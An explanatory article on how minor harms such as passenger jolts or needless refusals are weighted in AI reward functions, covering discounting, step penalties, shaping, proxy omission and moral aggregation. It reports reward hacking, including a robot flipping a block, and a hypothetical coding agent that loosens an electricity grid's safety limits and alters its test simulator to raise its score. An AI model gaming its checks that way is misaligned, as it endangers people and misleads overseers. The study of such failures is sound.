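# Counting minor harms in an AI system's objective

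## What it means to count a harm in an objective

Many AI systems search for, or learn, the behaviour that scores highest on a numerical measure. The people who build such a system have to decide which harms lower the score, and by how much. It is easy to overlook minor harms, which are slight for the person who bears them, such as a jolt, a delay or a chatbot's needless refusal to answer. But a system used on a large scale causes a very large number of them, and if they count at all, they enter the same calculation as injuries and deaths.

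If a company's driverless taxi software loses 0.01 points for every jolt to a passenger and 1,000 points for every injury, then 100,000 jolts lower its score as much as one injury. If the fleet causes a million jolts a day, a change to the driving that removed all of them would raise the score as long as it caused fewer than ten extra injuries a day, even if nobody at the company had considered that trade-off.

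When a cab's driving software brakes gently, it spares the passenger a jolt but needs a longer distance to stop. Suppose its objective counts an injury as 100,000 times as bad as a jolt. Braking gently then scores better than braking hard if it saves one jolt and adds slightly less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of an injury. Each such decision seems harmless, but passengers would not think the trade worthwhile, because software that makes it a million times a day will injure almost ten more people a day on average.

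### Rewards, returns and weights

The vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour through trial and feedback. At each time step the agent acts and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. A negative reward is a penalty. The *return* is the sum of all rewards, including penalties, over a course of events such as one trip or one day's driving. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. An *objective* is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise. In reinforcement learning it is normally the expected return, which is the average return over every course of events that might happen under a policy, weighted by how likely each one is.

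In the theory of rational choice, a *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome or course of events one number, higher for better. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the return does the same job in reinforcement learning, and that control engineers use the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it cost. Most of what follows applies to designers from any of these fields.

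In symbols, if *r*₁ is the reward at the first step and *T* is the last step, the return is

*G* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T.

Some tasks have no natural last step, and the sum could then grow without limit. The usual remedy is a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 by which each later step counts for less than the one before:

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two other interpretations of γ. It can either set how much the future matters relative to the present or account for a constant chance at every step that the process stops.

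A *weight* is the number that multiplies a harm or a benefit in the sum. Without discounting, the taxi company's return for a day is

*G* = (value of the trips) − 0.01 × (jolts) − 1,000 × (injuries).

Suppose the trips on two days have equal value, but one day has more jolts and the other has more injuries. Since each jolt has a weight of 0.01 and each injury a weight of 1,000, the two days have equal returns when there are 1,000 ÷ 0.01 = 100,000 extra jolts for each extra injury. This ratio is the exchange rate between the two harms. Choosing weights for any two terms in the sum sets an exchange rate between them, whether or not the designer meant to set one.

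Only the ratios between weights affect which policies are best. If the company multiplied every weight by seven, the same policies would still come out best, so a penalty of 0.01 is small or large only in comparison with the other weights. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, put this geometrically: only the direction of the weight vector matters, so a designer with *n* weights to set has *n* − 1 real decisions to make. Adding the same constant to every step's reward, however, can change which policy is best when some courses of events last longer than others, as Knox notes in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. A constant bonus per step encourages the agent to take longer, and a constant penalty discourages delay.

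Published rewards can imply odd exchange rates between outcomes. In one that Knox reproduces, a car crossing an intersection loses 0.01 points for every time step and 10 points for a collision, so 1,000 steps of delay lower the reward as much as a crash. Another gives 0.5 points for overtaking a vehicle and takes away 10 for a collision, so twenty overtakings offset one crash. The slides describe both as unweighted sums, and no further coefficients multiply these numbers, but the numbers themselves are weights.

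The reward at a single step need not be a weighted sum. Knox and his co-authors mention a conjunction as an alternative, in which a trip succeeds only if the car reaches the destination and hits nothing. Shi and Knox defend the weighted sum, arguing that it is easier to interpret and compute with, and that a designer can put any curvature into how each quantity is measured. The return adds the rewards from all the steps whichever form the designer picks, so a penalty that recurs on a thousand steps counts a thousand times.

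### What the designer has to decide

A calculation like the taxi company's depends on four choices: which harms to measure, what unit to measure them in, how much weight to give them, and what period and which people to include. The objective reflects a decision on each, even if the designer never thought about it.

An objective could measure many things. In their textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig say an automated taxi should reach the right place, save fuel and wear, obey the law, avoid disturbing other drivers, and provide safety, comfort and profit. They add that some of these goals conflict, so the design will need trade-offs. Shi and Knox suggest writing down every aim that comes to mind and asking why each one matters, which turns "drive smoothly" into "minimize passenger discomfort".

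However, no instrument measures discomfort directly, so the designer needs a *proxy objective*, a measurable objective that stands in for what the designer wants. The taxi company counts jolts, while Shi and Knox's own example uses a passenger satisfaction score. Both proxies are imperfect. Knox and colleagues describe a passenger who feels afraid because the driver brakes later than the passenger would like, even though the car stops safely. If the stop is smooth, a count of jolts misses this fear. A survey might catch it, but self-reports are biased, and surveying passengers on every trip may be too much of a nuisance.

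Choosing the unit also requires judgement. Counting each jolt as one event treats mild and violent jolts alike, and someone has to decide how violent a movement must be to count. Adding up measurements of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, treats ten slight movements as equal to one that is ten times as sharp. Knox and colleagues also explore converting everything into money, so that the terms can be added without weights. They find this more feasible than they had expected, partly because government agencies already use a "value of statistical life" to price small reductions in the risk of death. But the prices then act as weights. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million, so if passengers would pay ten cents to avoid a jolt, the calculation equates 116 million jolts with one death.

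To set the weights, Shi and Knox propose asking people to choose between hypothetical courses of events. Someone who judges one injury to be worse than 50,000 jolts rules out any weighting that counts an injury as less than 50,000 times as bad as a jolt. A question about 200,000 jolts might then set an upper limit on the ratio. When there are many weights, each answer also rules out some of the possible weightings, and the method picks questions that rule out many at once so that it needs few of them. The resulting weights are consistent by construction, but whether they are right depends on whether anybody can judge 50,000 jolts against an injury. Shi and Knox themselves allow that people without expertise may struggle with hypothetical cases far from their experience.

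The last choice is the span, which covers time and people. Over time, the discount factor changes the exchange rates between harms that occur at different moments. Knox gives the example of a car that makes ten decisions a second. With γ = 0.99, a reward keeps 10% of its value when it lies 23 seconds ahead and 0.1% when it lies 69 seconds ahead. In the taxi fleet's objective, that discount would reduce the weight of an injury one minute from now from 1,000 points to about 2.4, equal to about 240 jolts now. With γ = 0.999, the value takes nearly four minutes to fall to 10%. Knox distinguishes the discount factor in the task's definition, which determines which policy is best, from the one engineers set inside the learning algorithm to keep learning stable, usually at 0.99 or lower in the papers he has seen. The second can still lead the agent to learn a different policy from the best one.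 He advises leaving tasks with a natural end, such as a taxi trip, undiscounted in their definition.

Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and society at large among those with a stake in how a car drives. The taxi company's sum includes only jolts to passengers, so it omits a cyclist who has to swerve. It also doesn't depend on how the jolts are distributed among passengers. A thousand jolts to one commuter count the same as one jolt to each of a thousand riders. *Intelligent Agents* raises the corresponding question about distribution over time. It describes two cleaning robots that achieve the same average cleanliness, one by doing mediocre work all day and the other by working energetically with long breaks, and leaves readers to decide which is better.

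### Objectives learned from human judgements

Designers can have a program infer an objective from demonstrations of good behaviour, or from people's choices between pairs of outcomes, instead of writing the numbers themselves. Knox and colleagues explain that traditional methods of this sort learn only the weights and take the list of things to measure as given. Other methods train a neural network that takes in a whole outcome and returns one number.

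Chatbot developers use a network called a reward model to score answers during training. The weight it gives a minor harm can be inferred from its scores, though it isn't written anywhere in the network. Suppose the model takes off 1 point for a needless refusal and 20 points for a dangerous answer. Averaged over many requests, training then favours a change that prevents one dangerous answer but causes nineteen needless refusals, and disfavours it if it causes twenty-one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points to the tension in reducing many people's desires to a single function. A ratio learned from thousands of separate judgements may be one that none of the judges would endorse. It is also hard to check because, as Knox and colleagues observe, there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the utility function it should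 match.

### Three ways to go wrong

One mistake is to leave a harm out of the objective. The system is then indifferent to that harm, and even the smallest gain elsewhere is enough reason to cause more of it. If the taxi company rewarded progress towards the destination but didn't penalize jolts, hard braking would save a second here and there without lowering the reward. Knox and colleagues say that this kind of omission would likely lead to high acceleration and jerk.

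An objective sometimes gives an omitted harm an arbitrary weight rather than a weight of zero. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She trains it to recognise those kinds of ground and assigns rewards to them. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava, which it was not trained to recognise. Its terrain detector produces a meaningless classification, so the reward for crossing lava is an arbitrary number, and the robot may drive into it.

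*Reward hacking* is a related failure, in which a system scores highly on the stated objective in a way its designer did not want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that earned points for the height of a red block's underside and flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from the side effects of leaving something, such as the lava, out of the objective.

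Giving a minor harm a fixed weight keeps the system from ignoring it, but enough instances of the harm can then outweigh anything else in the objective, or make it best to leave every taxi parked. Giving injuries a larger weight only raises the number of jolts at which this happens. If an injury counts for a million points and a jolt for 0.01, it takes 100 million jolts to equal one injury, and a large enough fleet will produce that many over a long enough period.

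This need not be an error. Knox and colleagues argue that trading one real cost against another can raise overall utility, and that a correctly weighted penalty for fuel use would have a negligible effect on collisions because avoiding a crash matters so much more. On that view, the taxi company picked a bad number. This defence works only if a correct number exists, which some moral philosophers deny when they ask whether specks of dust in enough people's eyes could be worse than the torture of one person. The company would also have to set the number quite precisely. If the right penalty for a jolt were 0.001 points and the company set 0.01, the excess over a million jolts would come to 9,000 points a day, enough to justify almost nine injuries.

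A designer who finds this alarming may prefer to set a threshold and penalize only jolts sharper than that. But brisk braking still saves time, so the best-scoring policy brakes just within the threshold at every stop. Passengers again experience a million jolts a day, each slightly milder than before, and none of them is penalized. Applying the threshold to each trip instead of each jolt does not help much. If the first five jolts of every trip are exempt, a fleet that makes 200,000 trips a day can cause a million jolts a day without penalty.

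## How counted harms add up and what happens to harms left out

An agent that loses *c* points at every step has lost *cT* points after *T* steps, so even a tiny penalty exceeds any fixed amount if the task lasts long enough. Discounting limits the total. With a discount factor of γ, an endless run of penalties adds up to

*S* = *c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + …

Multiplying by γ gives the same series without its first term. So γ*S* = *S* − *c*, which rearranges to

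*S* = *c*/(1 − γ).

If *c* is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the total is 10, and half of it builds up in the first 69 steps.

Suppose this agent has nothing to gain by carrying on, but can stop at any time by taking a one-off penalty of *K* points. If it stops after *n* steps, it loses 10(1 − γⁿ) + γⁿ*K* in total, which is a weighted average of 10 and *K*. The best policy is therefore to stop immediately when *K* is below 10 and never to stop when *K* is above 10. For example, if a crash carries a 9-point penalty but ends the run of penalties, the agent does better to crash immediately than to carry on and lose 10 points.

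The limit of 10 depends heavily on the discount factor. It would be 1 if γ were 0.9 and 100 if γ were 0.999. Engineers who raise γ to make an agent plan further ahead also increase how much it will give up to escape a recurring penalty, and they may not notice this effect.

The total penalty also depends on the length of a time step. At ten decisions a second, a penalty of 0.1 per step comes to 60 points a minute without discounting. If the engineers upgrade the software to twenty decisions a second without changing the penalty, it comes to 120, so they need to halve *c* to keep the objective the same. With discounting, they also need to replace γ with its square root, or the agent will look only half as far ahead. If they adjust γ but not *c*, the endless total rises from 10 to almost 20. A penalty for each jolt avoids this problem only if the software counts every jolt once. If it subtracts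 points at each step on which the car brakes too sharply, half a second of hard braking counts five times before the upgrade and ten times after it.

In an exercise from Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Making Complex Decisions*, an agent can either gain 50 points and then lose 1 point at each of the next 100 steps, or lose 50 points and then gain 1 point at each of the next 100. Without discounting, the first option leaves the agent 50 points down. It becomes the better choice when the discount factor γ is below about 0.984. The exercise compares the choice to dumping pollutants into a lake.

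### A step penalty in a small grid

Russell and Norvig's best-known example of a step penalty is a grid of three rows and four columns. The agent starts in one corner, and the opposite corner is an exit worth +1. The square next to that exit in the same column is an exit worth −1, and a wall fills one square in the middle of the grid. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to one side or the other the remaining 20%, so walking past the −1 exit is risky. Entering any square that isn't an exit gives the same small reward, normally −0.04.

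In the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) works out the best policy for several ranges of that reward. Other policies are best between these ranges.

| Reward for each step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits and stay in the grid forever |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Reach the good exit without any risk of the bad one, even if this means walking into a wall many times |
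| −0.04 | Take the safer route to the good exit, but accept a small risk in the squares beside the bad one |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the good exit, even past the bad one |
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |

Each exit has the same value in every row of the table. The bad exit is four moves from the starting square and the good one is five, so once the penalty per step is large enough, the agent takes the bad exit to save a move. A simulated wolf learned to run into a rock for much the same reason.

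The order of the policies follows from a fact that the textbook gives as a hint in another exercise: the value of any fixed policy changes linearly with the step reward. Suppose a policy takes *N* steps on average and ends at the bad exit with probability *P*. Without discounting, its value is

(1 − *P*) × 1 + *P* × (−1) − *cN* = 1 − 2*P* − *cN*.

If each step carries a penalty of *c* points, a quicker policy is better than a slower one when it adds less than *c*/2 of risk for each step it saves. Saving one step justifies up to two extra percentage points of risk at a penalty of 0.04 points per step, and up to twenty at 0.4. As the penalty grows, the best policy never becomes slower, and its average result at the exit never improves.

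The grid's designer may have meant the penalty of −0.04 per step as a minor nuisance, and at that value the agent is fairly careful, but only by a small margin. Gao calculates the value of each move from the square diagonally next to the bad exit and three moves from the good one. Going back the long way is worth 0.651 and continuing past the bad exit is worth 0.632, a difference of about half the penalty for one step.

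### Why designers penalize steps anyway

Step penalties help agents learn faster. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) describes a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step. If all estimates start at zero and the only reward comes at the goal, the agent learns nothing until it reaches the goal by chance, which can take a time that grows exponentially with the number of states. If the agent loses a point at every step, actions it has tried look worse than untried ones, so it explores systematically. The time it needs then grows no faster than the number of actions multiplied by the square of the number of states.

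Sowerby and his co-authors repeated the comparison on a line of 60 states, with the agent at one end and the goal at the other. The agent learned faster with a penalty of 1 per step than with a reward of 1 at the goal, and a combination of the two worked about as well as the penalty alone. In a simple task like this, the penalty and the reward favour the same policy, which is to take the shortest path to the goal. They favour different policies when there is a second exit or a dangerous shortcut, as in Russell and Norvig's grid.

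Sowerby and colleagues gave each square of the textbook grid a random reward between −1 and 1, and only about one in 2,000 of these combinations made the intended policy the best one. Among those that did, learning speed varied widely. Using an optimisation program, the team then chose rewards of −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the good exit and −1 for the bad one. With these rewards, the agent preferred the intended action an average of 88,364 times over 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 times with the textbook's rewards. So a designer may have good reasons to pick a step penalty that is unrelated to how bad a step is for anybody, but the agent still trades that penalty against real harms.

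### How large a penalty for failure has to be

The obvious way to discourage harmful exits is to penalize them more. In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove that any penalty above some finite size makes the best policy avoid failure whenever failure is avoidable. Their proof covers systems without randomness in which an agent that can no longer avoid failure fails within some maximum time.

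The penalty has to be larger when failure comes later, because discounting shrinks it. If the earlier agent, which loses 0.1 points per step with a discount factor of 0.99, could escape those losses by an action that led to a failure 100 steps later, the penalty would have to exceed 10/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 27 points, to deter it. If the failure came 500 steps later, the penalty would have to exceed 1,500 points.

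Massiani and his co-authors work through a similar case, in which a robot on a shelf loses points until it reaches the far end and gains points while it falls off. With their default settings, the formula gives a minimum penalty of 4.4 for breaking on the floor if the fall takes one unit of time, 39 if it takes three and 295 if it takes five.

Counting minor harms can also raise the penalty needed for grave ones. In another example from Massiani and colleagues, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the only reward is for reaching the right orbit, any failure penalty above zero is enough. When they instead subtracted a point for each second of fast movement and a small amount for using the thruster, the failure penalty had to be at least 136, because crashing would otherwise score better than recovering from some safe positions.

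None of this applies neatly to a taxi, because all driving carries some risk. If a trip earns 10 points and an injury loses 10 million, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the chance of an injury is one in a million per trip. That risk is the *indifference point*. Raising the penalty to 100 million lowers it to one in 10 million, and if the taxi can't drive that safely, it stays parked. This is an *inaction trap*, in which an agent avoids penalties by doing nothing useful. Massiani and his colleagues expect that penalizing failure makes behaviour worse when no policy can rule failure out.

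A penalty doesn't let the designer ask for a moderate amount of risk either. In one of their examples, an agent can either stay safe and earn nothing, or earn a point and fail. The designer would accept an occasional failure, and the best policy within that limit takes the point one time in ten. With a penalty instead, the best policy always takes the point if the penalty is below 10 and never does if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two choices scores the same. A designer who wants to limit risk has to state the limit as a constraint.

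### Extra rewards that cancel out

Designers who want the faster learning without the side effects can use *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards or penalties to guide learning rather than to measure the outcome. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds

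*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′. For a taxi, the potential could be the distance to the destination with a minus sign in front, so that it rises as the car gets closer.

The proof takes a few lines. Over *T* steps, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + γ^(*T*−1)[γΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_(*T*−1))].

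Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, apart from those of the first and last states, so the sum collapses to

γ^*T* Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

If the task ends and the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The same is true of an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, because γ^*T* approaches zero as *T* grows. Since −Φ(*s*₀) depends only on the starting state, it changes the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

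A constant step penalty can take this form too. If every state has a potential of 10 and γ is 0.99, each step adds 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. But the potential of a final state is zero, so the step into it subtracts 10 points instead of 0.1. This exactly cancels the advantage that made a crash with a 9-point penalty attractive. An ordinary step penalty has no such deduction at the end, so it changes the best policy.

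Designers can't use potential-based shaping to penalize real harms, because a penalty for jolts is supposed to change which policy is best and this kind of shaping never does. Without discounting, a taxi that circles the block and returns to the same state gets a shaping total of zero, no matter how many laps it drives, whereas a penalty for jolts grows with every lap. The designer could include the number of jolts so far in the state and lower the potential with each one, but the taxi would then get back all the lost points at the end of the trip.

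Shaping rewards that don't cancel can distract an agent from its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an environment where one state is useful only for reaching a goal worth *M* points, and where reaching the goal sends the agent back for a very long wait. If the objective gives the intermediate state *M*/20 points per step, the best policy is to stay there forever. If a full cycle takes 1,000 steps, for example, pursuing the goal earns about *M*/1,000 per step, a fiftieth of what the agent earns by staying. If the bonus came from a potential instead, the agent would gain it on arrival and lose it on leaving, so it would have no reason to stay.

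### When leaving something out is costly

When an objective omits a harm, no penalty accumulates for it, and the damage comes from what the agent gives up to improve the things the objective counts. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with *L* attributes that people care about. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so past some point one can rise only if another falls. The designer gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only *J* of the attributes (*J* < *L*), and the robot keeps improving the proxy as far as the resource limit allows.

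If the process settles down, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that minimum, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Suppose two attributes, *a* and *b*, share ten units of a resource, and people's utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra unit of either attribute adds less than the one before. An even split gives the highest utility, 2 × ln 5 = 3.22. If the proxy includes only *a*, the robot moves everything it can from *b* to *a*. At *a* = 9.9, utility has fallen to −0.01. Going from there to *a* = 9.99 raises the proxy by less than 1% but lowers utility to −2.3, and utility keeps falling without limit as *b* approaches zero.

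Omission sometimes does less damage than this. If *b* could never drop below 1, the worst result would be ln 9 + ln 1 = 2.2. And if utility were *a* + *b*, the robot could move resources between *a* and *b* without any loss, because every split would be worth 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turn both of these exceptions into conditions of their main theorem. The theorem requires that, for any level of utility, however low, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, someone who keeps changing the world in any one direction must eventually reach a state that is impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns in every attribute ensure this, under some further technical assumptions. When the condition holds for every level, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute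 can fall far enough. When it fails, a robot can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Their illustration is a content recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so they put those two in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. If diversity and well-being can't go below zero, the outcome that maximizes the proxy has a utility of 14.1, while an even balance would give 20. Since the four attributes play the same part in the model, any other pair would do no better.

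For minor harms, the important condition is how bad an omitted attribute can get. Brakes can jolt a passenger only so hard, so leaving comfort out of a taxi's objective can't harm any one passenger very much. Total comfort across all passengers can fall much further, and the larger the fleet, the further it can fall. Whoever writes down the utility function has to decide whether that total is what matters, which is a moral question the theorem doesn't settle.

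### Changing the objective as things change

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was. Any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain. But the robot would have to protect things that nobody has listed, which the researchers consider hard to do reliably.

Alternatively, people could replace the proxy at regular intervals. This works if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes in the proxy. People should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility per unit of resource. Every improvement in such a proxy also improves utility for a while, and people have to choose again before that stops being true. Replacing the proxy doesn't help if the robot might ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, since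 the only safe response then is to switch the robot off immediately.

In the two-attribute world, suppose *a* starts at 2 and *b* at 8. An extra unit of *a* is worth about four times as much as an extra unit of *b*, so the designer tells the robot to raise *a*. Utility rises from 2.77 to 3.22 as *a* goes from 2 to 5, but if nobody intervenes, utility falls back to 2.77 by the time *a* reaches 8. A designer who checks after every unit can stop at the best point, *a* = 5, and one who stops slightly late, at 6, still gets 3.18. The robot therefore must not change the world faster than people can respond, or interfere with their ability to change its objective or turn it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if people always pair the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one and the robot leaves everything else alone.

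Listing every attribute doesn't make a fixed objective safe if its weights are slightly wrong. At the even split, a unit of *a* and a unit of *b* are worth the same, so the right exchange rate is one to one. Suppose the designer gets this rate wrong by 1% and gives the robot the proxy 1.01*a* + *b*. Every unit moved from *b* to *a* then raises the score by 0.01, wherever the robot starts, so the robot moves everything from *b* to *a*. With the proxy 1.01 ln *a* + ln *b*, the same error would move *a* only from 5 to about 5.02, with almost no harm. Following Shi and Knox's advice to put the curvature into how each quantity is measured can therefore keep a small error in the weights from becoming disastrous.

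### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe for a very capable agent to pursue. Their analysis does not use a list of attributes. It covers objectives that score outcomes rather than actions and that stay fixed once the agent starts work. An outcome can be a whole course of events, so the return in reinforcement learning is such an objective if the rewards depend only on what happens.

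They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of agent. One follows a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of what people want, like a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which would fall over and lie there. It is useless but does little damage. The other knows exactly how the world works and pursues an arbitrary goal. It does much worse by human standards because it can rearrange the world to suit that goal. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two agents' results. Depending on the threshold, a catastrophe could be anything from somewhat worse than inaction to a true disaster.

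Their example of how this might happen involves a minor harm that the designer did count. A utility company gives a coding agent control of an electricity grid's software and penalizes it for outages. Most outages are brief protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator meant to test its code. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The company could correct this mistake once it knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible mistakes to list in advance.

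Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the objective has to carry about people's true preferences:

bits ≥ *D*/*p*.

Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. *D* measures the gap between the safety threshold *v* and a value *q*, which is slightly above what the agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve:

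*D* = *v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*)).

The designer has to divide by *p* because she doesn't know which outcomes the agent can reach. If it can reach only one outcome in a million, she needs to identify about a million good ones before she can expect to find one within its reach.

If *v* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. With *p* at one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A person's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the objective would require at least 2.3 billion choices. Marklund and his co-authors suggest much higher figures for their coding agent. Describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to describe millions or billions of them.

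These figures depend on the strong assumption that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. In reality, someone who objects to one blackout will object to most blackouts. Marklund and his co-authors partly address this by sorting outcomes into groups, so that one judgement settles the value of a whole group but reveals nothing about other groups. They argue that *p* could remain tiny, assuming the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But a group as broad as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" would be attainable in most environments. If *p* were 0.5, the minimum in the example would fall below five bits. How much people's preferences generalise from one case to another is an empirical question, and the researchers leave a fuller treatment to future work.

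They also prove that an objective with very little information can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. The agent starts from a harmless policy and needs a larger gain in score to justify moving further from it. For any amount of information above zero, some objective and some degree of optimisation together do better than the harmless policy, as long as the harmless policies aren't all equally good. Developers do something similar when they keep a chatbot close to its original model during training or stop the training early, but the theorem doesn't specify when to stop.

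### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Unlimited optimisation is safe if the proxy is accurate enough for every outcome the agent can reach. Suppose the proxy's score for each of these outcomes is within ε of its true utility. The agent picks the outcome with the highest score, and that outcome's utility is at most ε below its score. The best outcome scores no higher, and its utility is at most ε above its own score. The agent's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best outcome.

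A proxy can be accurate on average and still lead an optimiser to a terrible outcome. If the proxy scores 999,999 outcomes correctly but gives a terrible one the highest score, a perfect optimiser will choose the terrible one. Engineers who test the proxy on a random sample of outcomes would probably miss the error.

A less accurate proxy can be safe if the world limits the damage. If a proxy rises with every attribute but has the wrong weights, an agent maximizing it will never choose an outcome when another available outcome is better in one attribute and no worse in the others. If all the outcomes that remain are acceptable, the agent's choice will be acceptable whatever the weights. In the two-attribute world, that would be true if something kept *a* and *b* each at 1 or above.

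Engineers can use conditions like these to decide what to check, such as how far an omitted attribute could fall or whether some reachable outcome has a score that is much too high, but not to calculate the probability that a particular system will fail. Marklund and his colleagues assume an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for its objective, whereas developers usually stop training before that point and then deploy a model that no longer learns. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything while people use it, but some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. Marklund and his colleagues list as an open problem the conditions under which such a model would be safe.

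Good test results aren't much reassurance about a more capable system with the same objective. Suppose engineers test the robot in the two-attribute world while it can only raise *a* from 2 to 5. Both the proxy and people's utility go up at every step, and the engineers can't tell from the data that raising the proxy any further will make people worse off.

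## Moral arguments over whether many small harms can outweigh a great one

The taxi company's objective treats enough jolts as equal to an injury, even if each jolt happens to a different passenger. Combining harms to different people, or at different times, into one judgement is called *aggregation*. Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether small harms aggregate without limit.

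### Three cases

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) imagines a vast number of people with minor headaches. The headaches will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person, which would stop them immediately. Norcross is writing for consequentialists, who hold that an act is permissible if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. If headaches and deaths can be compared at all, and more headaches are worse than fewer, a consequentialist seems bound to accept that some finite number of headaches would justify the killing, though many people think no number would.

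Some of them may object only to the killing. Thomas Scanlon's example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) involves no killing. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, his rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match, which has an hour left, for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him immediately, however many millions are watching.

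The most extreme case comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked in 2007 whether it would be worse for one person to suffer 50 years of torture or for 3^^^3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. Two arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 3³, or 3²⁷, which *Knuth's Up-Arrows and the Hyper-Operators* gives as 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of only four threes equals a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

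Yudkowsky stipulated that the specks cause no car crashes or other distant effects. He thinks the specks are worse. In the comments under *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he explained that he had picked a number large enough to make calculation unnecessary.

### The spectrum argument

Nearly everyone accepts some trades between small harms and larger ones. Norcross points out that if no number of headaches could outweigh anything worse, one mildly sprained ankle would be worse than billions of headaches. That seems implausible, so enough headaches outweigh a sprain. In the same way, enough sprains outweigh a broken ankle, and so on through worse injuries until enough mutilations outweigh a death. Together, these comparisons imply that some number of headaches outweighs a death.

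The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog revived this argument in March 2026. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) reduces it to two premises:

1. Replacement: if a pain becomes very slightly milder but vastly more people suffer it, things have got worse.
2. Transitivity: when one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is also worse than the third.

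Suppose immersion in water at 200 degrees Fahrenheit is torture. A hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees would be worse than one person at 200, and 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees would be worse still. After 9,000 such steps, the water is at 110 degrees, which is merely uncomfortable, and the number of people is 100⁹⁰⁰⁰, a 1 followed by 18,000 zeros. By transitivity, their discomfort is worse than the original torture.

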